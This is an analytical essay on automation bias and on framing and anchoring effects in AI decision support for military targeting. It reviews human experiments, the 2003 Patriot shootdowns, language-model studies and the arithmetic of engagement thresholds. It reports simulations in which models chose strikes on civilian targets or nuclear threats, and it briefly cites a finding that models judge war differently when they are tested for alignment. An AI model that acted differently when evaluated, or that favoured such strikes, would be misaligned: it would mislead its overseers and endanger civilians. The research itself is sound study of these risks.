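Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They could see enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but in the five harder ones the experimenters hid one of the three features completely.

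After participants answered, most received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. The survey then reminded participants of their first answer and let them keep or change it. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

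Kahn and colleagues counted every switch to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias, and every failure to follow a correct one as algorithm aversion. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
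| Estimated rate of following wrong advice, among wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all analysed trials, including those in which the participant could not have made the error. The advice was wrong about half the time, so cadets could have followed wrong advice in roughly 258 of their 516 trials. They did so in 20, or 7.8 percent of those 258. The same calculation for the public gives 18 percent. Both figures are close to those in the bottom row, which Kahn and colleagues estimated with a statistical model restricted to wrong-advice trials. The model's 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. Cadets made this error less than half as often as the public, whether it is measured as a share of all trials or only of wrong-advice trials, but the model's estimate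 of 8.3 percent is the better guide to how often a cadet follows a machine's wrong advice.

It is unclear why the cadets did better. They scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the comparison group scored 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. People who cannot do a task have more reason to take advice. The cadets also knew more about AI and were less likely to think it more accurate than humans. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, though five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. AI background did not predict errors in this analysis, which is evidence against the idea that the cadets were just further along Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

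Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education caused the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the two groups took the survey three years apart.

### What the "aversion" figure measures

The aversion figure in the table probably includes many people who rejected nothing, so the table may overstate how much more likely both groups were to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should have been about 524 easier trials with AI advice of any kind. They analysed 516, which leaves almost no room for excluding trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed.

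If the count includes those trials, cadets would count as averse to algorithms when they identified the aircraft correctly, read that the AI agreed and kept their answer. That would explain why they "rejected" 229 of roughly 258 correct recommendations, or 89 percent. If they were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, correct advice contradicted them only about 60 times, and they changed their answer in about half of those cases. The similarity between the two groups would then mean little. The aversion rate could not rise much above 50 percent of all trials, and both groups would be near that ceiling mainly because most people had no reason to switch.

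Some participants kept a wrong first answer after correct advice, and distrust of AI is only one possible reason. They may have anchored on their own answer, as the intelligence analysts did with their first choice of enemy route, and the survey's reminder of that answer could have strengthened the effect. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Neither the cadets nor the comparison group switched answers significantly more or less often for a human analyst than for an AI, which suggests that they had no special distrust of machines.

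The random advice creates a further difficulty, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information. Participants would have done best in the easier rounds by studying the picture and ignoring the recommendation. A cadet who did so perfectly would have shown no automation bias and the highest possible algorithm aversion. Participants could not know the advice was random, and some had read in the survey that the adviser had been extensively tested. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for these well-tested advisers as for those still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of good judgement, given the information the cadets had, but some of the 20 errors may therefore have been reasonable deference of the kind Collins describes.

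### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky used a more realistic setting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they closely replicated a military's decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants considered proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human analysts.

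Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people. The difference was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the intelligence. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

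The comparison shows which source participants preferred, but not whether they relied on either too much. Suppose half the proposed targets are mistakes, and officers can't tell good targets from bad. If they approve 80 percent of the strikes that analysts propose and 70 percent of those that the system proposes, they are averse to the algorithm relative to the analysts, yet they still approve 70 percent of its mistakes. To detect automation bias, experimenters would need to know which recommendations were wrong and how often participants approved those.

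The preference for intelligence from human analysts could also have been reasonable. An officer might assume that an analyst had considered the context of a report and that software had not. Extra detail would then close the gap because participants could examine the evidence directly instead of guessing its quality from its source. This result is encouraging for designers who want people to engage with a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions were better, since detail can also make a bad target more convincing.

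### Australian trainees and labelled video

In the third experiment, participants watched the scene itself. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy in the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching the team. The stranger might carry a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and the experimenters deliberately made some of the labels wrong. The orders allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

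The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The object the stranger was holding often mattered much more. In one set of clips, participants did far worse when the person carried a camera instead of a rifle. If Dobos and colleagues used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper versions of these clips imply that participants were right about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels could have greatly improved decisions in the camera clips, but there is no sign that they did.

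The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Even in the most precisely measured set of clips, labels could have raised the chance of a correct decision from 50 to about 60 percent without producing a clear result. Dobos and colleagues also told participants beforehand that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. And the labels only named objects, whereas a targeting system may recommend an attack.

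Dobos and colleagues suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. If so, automation bias should be weakest where operators can see the target directly and strongest where they have little information beyond the machine's output.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, local time, during the Iraq war, a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq began its descent towards an airbase in Kuwait. The computer of an American Patriot battery classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions. The crew, who saw symbols on a radar display, fired and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

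The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several causes. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent happened to fit the criteria. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

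Broad criteria make a missile symbol less reliable, although it looks the same on the screen. The real numbers are not public, but suppose a battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every real anti-radiation missile. If its criteria catch the missile but also fit one friendly aircraft in 200, there will be five false alarms for each real missile, and the symbol will be correct one time in six. If the criteria fit only one friendly aircraft in 5,000, it will be correct five times in six. A crew that trusted the symbol equally in both cases would rely on it too much when the criteria were broad.

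The crew's main cross-check offered little protection. Patriot sends a coded query to an aircraft's identification equipment, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the pilot and navigator. But the missing reply was one of the criteria behind the missile symbol, so it could not independently confirm the symbol. The battery had also not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, which made the lack of a reply even weaker evidence of an enemy.

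On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary gave no details. Agreement between two batteries would be weak confirmation in such a case, because similar systems using similar criteria can make the same mistake.

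The crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense". But the British inquiry criticised the rules themselves and the training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

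Whether the crew showed automation bias therefore depends on whose knowledge is the standard. They trusted the symbol more than its accuracy warranted, but somebody else had told them how much to trust the machine, as with the workers in the student-prediction experiment. Given what they knew, and with perhaps a minute before a missile could hit them, deferring to the machine may have been reasonable. Much of the error lay in the Army's estimate of its own system, which it passed on through training and doctrine.

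The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. But a larger formal role would not have been enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita point out that in some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The operator had the authority to refuse but lacked the independent information and training that would have given them a reason to.

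Accident inquiries are biased evidence because investigators look closely at engagements that went wrong, and far less at those in which a crew trusted the system and destroyed a real missile, or doubted it and spared an aircraft. The Patriot cases therefore show how over-reliance can happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

### What survey experiments leave out

Extra time helps operators only if they can use it to obtain evidence the machine has not already used. The Patriot crew had about a minute and the West Point cadets had 10 seconds at most, yet the crew was in some ways under more pressure. In the easier rounds, the screen showed the cadets everything they needed. The information that might have saved the Tornado was in the wider picture of the airspace available to the battalion headquarters. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another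 battery, because its own battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Doctrine can also make it normal to accept a machine's recommendation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. In the experiments, by contrast, participants had to make every final decision themselves, and no superior expected them to accept the advice. The Navy took nearly the opposite approach with Aegis, a system with similar automatic functions. Several sailors help identify each track, and manuals have warned them that the equipment can fail. That approach has risks too, as when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded accurate Aegis data.

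The Patriot record also complicates Kahn and colleagues' hopeful conclusion about military education. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but they had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. Critics of the Army's air-defence training said it relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Training can therefore increase automation bias as well as reduce it, depending on how often trainees encounter machine errors and what happens to them when they overrule the machine.

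Repeated use may be the largest difference. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Patriot had gained a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita think this contributed to operators' trust in 2003. If a system makes one wrong recommendation in 500 and an operator sees ten a week, the operator will go almost a year, on average, between errors. Checking every recommendation will seem like wasted effort for most of that time, and the operator may have stopped doing it by the time an error appears. A survey with ten rounds in which half the advice is wrong cannot reproduce this experience and may teach participants to be suspicious.

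The same difference could help reconcile the Israeli experiments with press reports that officers in Gaza sometimes approved recommendations from the Lavender targeting system in as little as 20 seconds. Participants who know that researchers are studying their choices may think harder about a single strike than an officer who has already approved a long list of targets that day and has more waiting.

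## Anchoring and framing in language models that advise on force

An officer with a long list of strikes to approve may read only a summary of each one. If a language model wrote the summaries, the wording and order of the intelligence it was given may have skewed them. A language model is software that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. From a briefing, it can write a summary, compare courses of action or recommend one.

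### How wording reaches the recommendation

A language model breaks a briefing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and ratings of answers to make useful replies more likely.

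A language model may give different answers to two equivalent briefings. "90 percent likely hostile" and "10 percent likely civilian" consist of different tokens, so the model's calculation starts from different numbers. Training can teach a model to treat the two phrases alike, but a program that receives only the probability does so automatically.

Suppose under one wording a model gives "strike" a probability of 55 percent and "hold" 45 percent. If a second wording cuts the odds of "strike" by a third, its probability falls to 45 percent and "hold" becomes the more likely answer. If the probability of "strike" had started at 95 percent, the same cut would have lowered it only to 93 percent. Wording therefore matters most in close cases, which are also when an officer is most likely to want advice.

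Most systems select tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same briefing differently on different runs. To demonstrate a framing effect, experimenters have to show that answers to two wordings differ more than repeated answers to one wording. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are in principle also susceptible to framing. Each step becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a first step that adopts the briefing's framing can influence all the later ones.

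### Where language models advise armed forces

US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Pentagon's suppliers have been changing since. In August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini in the Pentagon's general AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), though access to a general portal doesn't show that a model advises on targets. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was also starting to deploy leading models tuned for military use.

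Other projects come closer to the decision to attack. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes software agents intended to speed up the search for targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists earlier American contracts, including Thunderforge, a 2025 project in which Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril use language models to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wargames.

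These models advise and don't control weapons, so an officer can still reject skewed advice. But the officer is a weaker safeguard if they have read the same briefing that the model was given. If the phrase "assumed enemy" affects both the officer's judgment and the model's advice, the two may agree, and the officer may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

### Gains and losses in a border dispute

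*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) is the most direct test of framing in military advice. Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave seven scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Payne counts the two Claude settings as separate models, for a total of five. The models were released between early 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and May 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4), and all are well behind the current generation.

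In the border dispute, the model played the leader of a country whose rival had moved forces into a contested region. It could negotiate for a guaranteed 0.5 points of territorial control, match the rival's forces for a 50 percent chance of 1 point, or escalate for a 25 percent chance of 2 points. Each option is worth 0.5 points on average. The gain version presented the crisis as an opportunity to expand, and the loss version presented it as a risk of permanently losing territory.

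Payne collected 25 answers from each model for each version and excluded the few that software could not read. Across the five models, the share of answers that matched the rival rose from 32.5 percent in the gain version to 74.8 percent in the loss version. No model chose to escalate in either version.

Payne also scored each answer 0 for the safe option, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the riskiest. The last column below shows the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, averaged over the five models. A positive number means the models took more risk when facing losses, as people tend to.

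| Scenario | Option shown | Gain version | Loss version | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Riskiest | 0.8% | 85.6% | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | Middle | 32.5% | 74.8% | +0.43 |
| Maritime crisis | Middle | 45.4% | 75.0% | +0.32 |
| Border dispute in French | Middle | 56.7% | 68.8% | +0.19 |
| Business merger | Middle | 37.6% | 34.4% | −0.03 |
| Trade route | Middle | 17.9% | 12.0% | −0.04 |
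| Career change | Middle | 52.0% | 12.0% | −0.51 |

Payne claims in the abstract that military scenarios generate "far larger" framing effects than civilian ones. The figures do not support this. The civilian sporting scenario had by far the largest effect, about four times that of the border dispute. The career scenario also moved the models further than any military one, though in the opposite direction. In the discussion, Payne claims more narrowly that the sporting and most explicitly military scenarios had stronger effects than the other civilian and trade ones, but the career result contradicts that too unless only effects in the usual human direction count.

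In both English-language confrontations over territory, all five models took more risk when outcomes were framed as losses, although the change was not statistically significant for every model. In the trade dispute, framing had almost no overall effect. Three models took slightly more risk under the loss frame and GPT-4o took slightly less. Only Gemini's change was significant, and it was towards less risk, the opposite of the human pattern.

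### A different wording or a different situation

Payne's two versions differ in more than wording. In the sporting scenario, the team is level in one version and 15 points behind with two minutes left in the other. A coach who is far behind has good reason to abandon a cautious plan, even if the stated options cannot close the gap. In the loss version of the border dispute, the rival has occupied land that "rightfully" belongs to the leader's country, while in the gain version the rival's provocation is presented as a justification for expansion. A leader could, without being inconsistent, find force more acceptable for recovering occupied land than for exploiting a crisis.

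The equal averages also cover only points of territory. In one answer, o3 wrote that all three options had the same expected territorial value, then factored in the casualties and wider conflict that escalation might bring, which are real reasons to prefer one option to another. The shift from 32.5 to 74.8 percent therefore reflects both the wording and a difference in circumstances, unlike in the disease problem, where both descriptions gave the same number of deaths.

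Payne's purely mathematical version has the opposite weakness. It gave GPT-4o and o3 the same probabilities in symbols, with a starting point either at or below a reference level. When the prompt allowed indifference, o3 rated the options equal in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 196. When the prompt required a choice, both models picked the certain option in every valid answer. The framing effect disappeared, and Payne concludes that the effect comes from the language of the scenarios.

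But the mathematical prompt also included a rule for valuing outcomes. Each point was worth the same whether it was gained or lost, and the models were asked to choose the action with the highest expected value. A model that followed those instructions could not show a framing effect. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could add the same rule to the border story, or remove the story without supplying a rule. If adding the rule alone removed the effect, the effect would be partly due to leaving the goal unstated.

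*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) also supports Payne's broader point that the subject of a story can change a model's choice. The study set the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does than if both do, in thousands of different stories. GPT-4o cooperated 72 percent of the time with allies and 44 percent with enemies. That difference may be sensible, since an alliance is a reason for trust. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, however, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time in real-world settings and 37 percent in imaginary ones, which is harder to justify. The study tested three models, all from 2024.

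### The same odds in different words

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine a vote by everyone alive. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies unless at least half choose B. They worded the question in two ways with almost identical payoffs, one stressing the individual's own survival and the other pointing out that everyone would survive if most people chose B. The share choosing B rose from 4.3 percent under the first wording to 68.8 percent under the second. Claude models went from 0 to 71 percent, while DeepSeek models moved only from 25 to 35 percent.

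The second wording probably caused the change by making a collective goal prominent. The two descriptions also differ slightly about an exact tie, but a tie is too unlikely to explain such a change. For a military adviser, the corresponding wordings might be "protect the ship" and "bring everyone home", which can describe the same orders but draw attention to different people.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a test called FrameBench-HPS to isolate the effect of how probabilities are worded. Its 240 scenarios cover health, money, careers and legal disputes, but no military cases. Each scenario was given four different chances of success, and each chance was worded neutrally, as a gain and as a loss, for 2,880 prompts in total. For example, a user considering an investment might mention a 60 percent chance that it will turn out well, or a 40 percent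 chance that it won't. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

Across seven models released between July 2024 and February 2026, the answer changed category between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of cases. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63 percent. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, followed by a change from "yes" to "uncertain". The rate varied widely by model:

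| Model | Released | Answer changed category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | September 2025 | 21.6% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers disagreed 7.1 percent of the time when the same wording was repeated and 34.3 percent when opposite wordings were used.

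The low reversal rate is reassuring only if the difference between "uncertain" and "no" doesn't matter. In a targeting system, "uncertain" might send a drone back for another look, while "no" might remove the target from the list. A change from "yes" to "uncertain" could also determine whether an analyst examines a strike before it reaches the commander.

The effect also differs in direction from Payne's, as loss wording made the FrameBench models more cautious but made Payne's models bolder in the territorial disputes. This is probably because the loss wording in FrameBench describes the chance that a proposed action will fail, while in Payne's scenarios it describes the leader's starting position. A military briefing can contain both, so a designer cannot assume that loss wording always encourages attack or always discourages it.

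### Restating the probabilities

Zhang, Cui and colleagues also tried stating both probabilities in one standard sentence, such as "The chance of a good outcome is 60 percent and the chance of not getting one is 40 percent." In the three-model follow-up, this cut category changes from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of ordinary variation between runs. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore positive or negative phrasing reduced them only to 22.8 percent.

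The improvement is in consistency and doesn't show whether the advice was right, since a model could recommend the same bad strike under every wording. The method also requires someone to know what the remaining probability covers. If an aircraft has a 70 percent chance of being hostile, the other 30 percent may include airliners, friendly jets and false radar tracks, so calling all of it "civilian" would introduce a new error.

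Framing without numbers is harder to standardise. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and social dilemmas while trying to keep the facts fixed, and allowed the models only two answers. Each frame favoured the option that a model had first rejected. The frames flipped 28.6 percent of decisions on average, but paraphrases with no intended frame flipped about 18 percent, so much of the instability was a general sensitivity to wording.

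Emphasising different values had the clearest effect beyond that baseline, while vivid language had none on average. Contrasting immediate with long-term consequences had an especially strong effect in medical triage, where it flipped 55 to 79 percent of decisions, compared with 13 to 42 percent for paraphrases. A briefing about a target that may soon disappear would naturally use similar language. These figures come from three small models of seven or eight billion parameters released in 2024, but Hwang and colleagues report the same patterns in larger and closed-source models.

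Hwang and colleagues found that simple instructions meant to make the models more objective increased framing sensitivity, whereas a similar instruction helped somewhat in FrameBench. The tasks and models differ too much to explain the discrepancy. Together, the results give little support for relying on an instruction such as "ignore the framing" as a safeguard.

### Choosing targets and threatening nuclear use

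Drinkall tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all released between May 2024 and March 2025, select targets in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

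| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions. Random selection would have produced 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama 3.1 avoided these targets most of the time. The type of target therefore affected the models' choices, although a single choice can still mean bombing a hospital. Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the available actions strikes may have encouraged aggression. The study also has no human comparison group.

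In a part of the design that resembles a framing test, Drinkall changed only the region named in the scenario and kept the fictional countries and their options the same. The region had no clear effect on civilian strikes, but it did affect some dual-use strikes. Gemini 2.5 chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes when the conflict was in the Middle East than when it was in the South China Sea. There was no sign of a uniform regional bias across target types, and differences between models were generally larger than those between regions.

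The strikes also became more harmful as the conflicts continued. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an estimated death toll based on past attacks, and the average estimate per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since every turn began with a summary of recent events, earlier violence may have anchored what the models treated as a normal response. The models may also have been reacting to a war that had become worse, and the simulation cannot separate these explanations.

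*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), published in August, covers newer systems. It added phrases to crisis scenarios and counted how often models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons. One pair of additions raised DeepSeek's rate from 15.8 to 24.0 percent. Claude's rate rose from 9.6 to 10.7 percent, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Some of the added language described an existential threat, so DeepSeek may have treated it as new information about the stakes. Even so, the contrast shows that a result for one model may not hold for another.

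Behaviour in such tests may not carry over to real use, because a model's judgements about war can depend on whether its values are being tested (*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, 2026).

### Anchoring on a first answer or number

The most relevant anchoring test for threat assessment is one that requires a model to revise an earlier answer. *DERELAB* (2026) examined conversations in which later information sometimes changed the correct answer. Some problems involved default reasoning, which applies a general rule until an exception appears. For example, an aircraft in a civilian corridor is normally an airliner, but a reliable report that it has fired a missile should override that assumption.

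When the correct answer to a default-reasoning problem changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, did so 2 percent of the time. Anchoring also depended heavily on the task, as GPT-5.1's rate was 5 percent on problems about which properties members of a category inherit.

Most other studies use numbers as anchors. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell an item to another. In some negotiations, they told the seller to open with a price above its target. In one apartment rental example with GPT-4o on both sides, an opening rent of $2,550 led to an agreement at $2,150, while an opening rent of $2,750 led to one at $2,450. The buyers did worse financially, but GPT-4o buyers were slightly more satisfied on average, apparently because they had won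 a concession.

A high opening offer can be evidence of what a seller will accept, so it may be reasonable for a buyer to move somewhat towards it. But the apartment buyer paid $300 more when the opening offer was only $200 higher. The military equivalent would be an adversary's opening demand in a crisis, or a first casualty estimate that planners later treat as a baseline.

### Whether reasoning helps

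Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less prone to anchoring, but their results are mixed. They scored each buyer on a scale where 1 means paying its target price and 0 means paying the highest price it should accept. The table shows how much the seller's high opening offer lowered the score.

| Buyer | Not warned about the tactic | Warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
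| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4o, but QwQ did better than Qwen2.5, the model its developers built it from. With a warning, the anchor did not worsen QwQ's performance on average. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. An operator cannot count on such a warning in war, because an opponent who plants a misleading first report will try to hide the tactic.

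Payne's results suggest that reasoning also has a limited effect on framing. In the border dispute, Claude Sonnet 4's risk score was 0.64 higher in the loss version without extended reasoning and 0.56 higher with it. The reasoning model o3 calculated expected values in about 85 percent of its military answers but still took more risk in the loss version. The options had equal expected values, so the calculation could not determine which one it chose.

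Anchoring has persisted in later models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) measured how closely outcomes in negotiation games followed the anchor, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, released in September 2025, and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tested seven models, all released in 2025 or later, with increasing amounts of reasoning. Across the group, anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as it does in humans.

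Anchoring may be strongest when a model is unsure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, while less confident models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. If this also applies to threat assessment, an arbitrary first number would do the most damage when a contact is ambiguous. A confident model, however, might also resist a correct new report.

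### Imitation or resemblance

One explanation for these patterns is that human writing contains biases, and models that predict such writing may reproduce them. Payne argues that models acquire people's mental shortcuts along with their language.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy behaviour described in a prompt. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. That choice reveals no preference for Tenits, since 28 is more than 26. The models still favoured Tenits afterwards, and all of GPT-4o's explanations wrongly described the people's choice as a preference.

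In another experiment, researchers gave the models findings about people who were unusually averse to losses or unusually willing to risk them, and the models' bets shifted in the same direction. A study of 43 people shifted the bets about as much as one of 10,583. A military advisory model with access to past strike decisions might likewise copy a few officers' habits, whether or not those officers had been right.

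In a further experiment, giving the models research papers on loss aversion changed their bets. This result is less convincing because the prompt instructed the models to answer using only the information in the paper. A model that interpreted this as a request to act like the people described would be following instructions, and its answers would be weak evidence of where its usual biases come from.

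Similar behaviour can also have different causes in people and machines. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment and variations on it with six small models from 2019 to 2024. It calculated the probability that each model gave to every percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers. High anchors mostly shifted probability towards higher percentages. Valencia-Clavijo stresses that this similarity to human behaviour does not show that the models share the mental process behind it.

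A third explanation is that some biases follow from processing information in sequence, whether a brain or a computer does it. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues for this explanation and tests it by placing an irrelevant number at each of eight positions in a passage and measuring its effect on 12 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. If position matters, removing human bias from the training text would not be enough, and designers would also have to vary the order of the evidence.

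The strongest evidence against simple imitation of human biases comes from a broad test of recent models in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. Of the five biases tested other than anchoring, four, including framing, ran opposite to the human direction in every model, and the fifth was small and inconsistent. The test used only five questions per bias, but the choice of questions is unlikely to explain such uniform reversals. Successive rounds of training against human-like errors may have pushed the models past neutral. A correction designed for human framing effects could then push such a model's advice further from neutral.

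## How goals, weights and thresholds decide what is attacked

Even if a language model estimated, without any framing effects, that an aircraft was 70 percent likely to be hostile, an officer would still have to decide whether 70 percent is enough to justify shooting it down. That depends on how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner and how bad it would be to let an attacker through. People enter both judgments into an autonomous weapon system as numbers before the mission. In a decision-support system, similar numbers determine which targets a person sees.

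### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a false attack has cost F, a miss has cost M, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that a contact is hostile is p, attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since the attack is a mistake only if the contact is civilian. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Attacking costs less when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

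p > F / (F + M)

The system attacks when the estimated probability that a contact is a valid target exceeds the engagement threshold, which is the penalty for a false attack divided by the sum of the penalties for a false attack and a miss. If the designers consider a false attack nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. If they consider the two errors equally bad, it is 0.5. On the same evidence, a system therefore spares a contact rated 0.7 at the first threshold and attacks it at the second. The decision for this contact changes at the point where a false attack is considered 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a miss.

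Only the ratio of the penalties for the two errors matters, so penalties of 90 and 10 also give a threshold of 0.9. Anyone who sets a threshold therefore chooses a ratio, even if they don't think about it. A programmer may pick 0.5 because it is the usual default in software that sorts things into two classes. In a weapon, a threshold of 0.5 gives destroying an airliner the same penalty as missing an attacker.

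An attack on a hostile target can also kill bystanders, and a threshold based only on the target's identity doesn't account for that harm. If a strike causes additional harm B whether or not the target is hostile, the threshold becomes (F + B) / (F + M). With F and M both at 1 and B at 0.25, it rises from 0.5 to 0.625. Once B is as large as M, the threshold reaches 1 and no level of certainty justifies the strike.

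The formula also assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that seven in ten contacts rated 0.7 are hostile. If only 75 percent of contacts rated 0.9 are hostile, a system with a threshold of 0.9 fires at contacts it should attack only if a false attack is at most three times as bad as a miss, though its designers may believe they set that ratio at nine.

### Weighing military value against civilian harm

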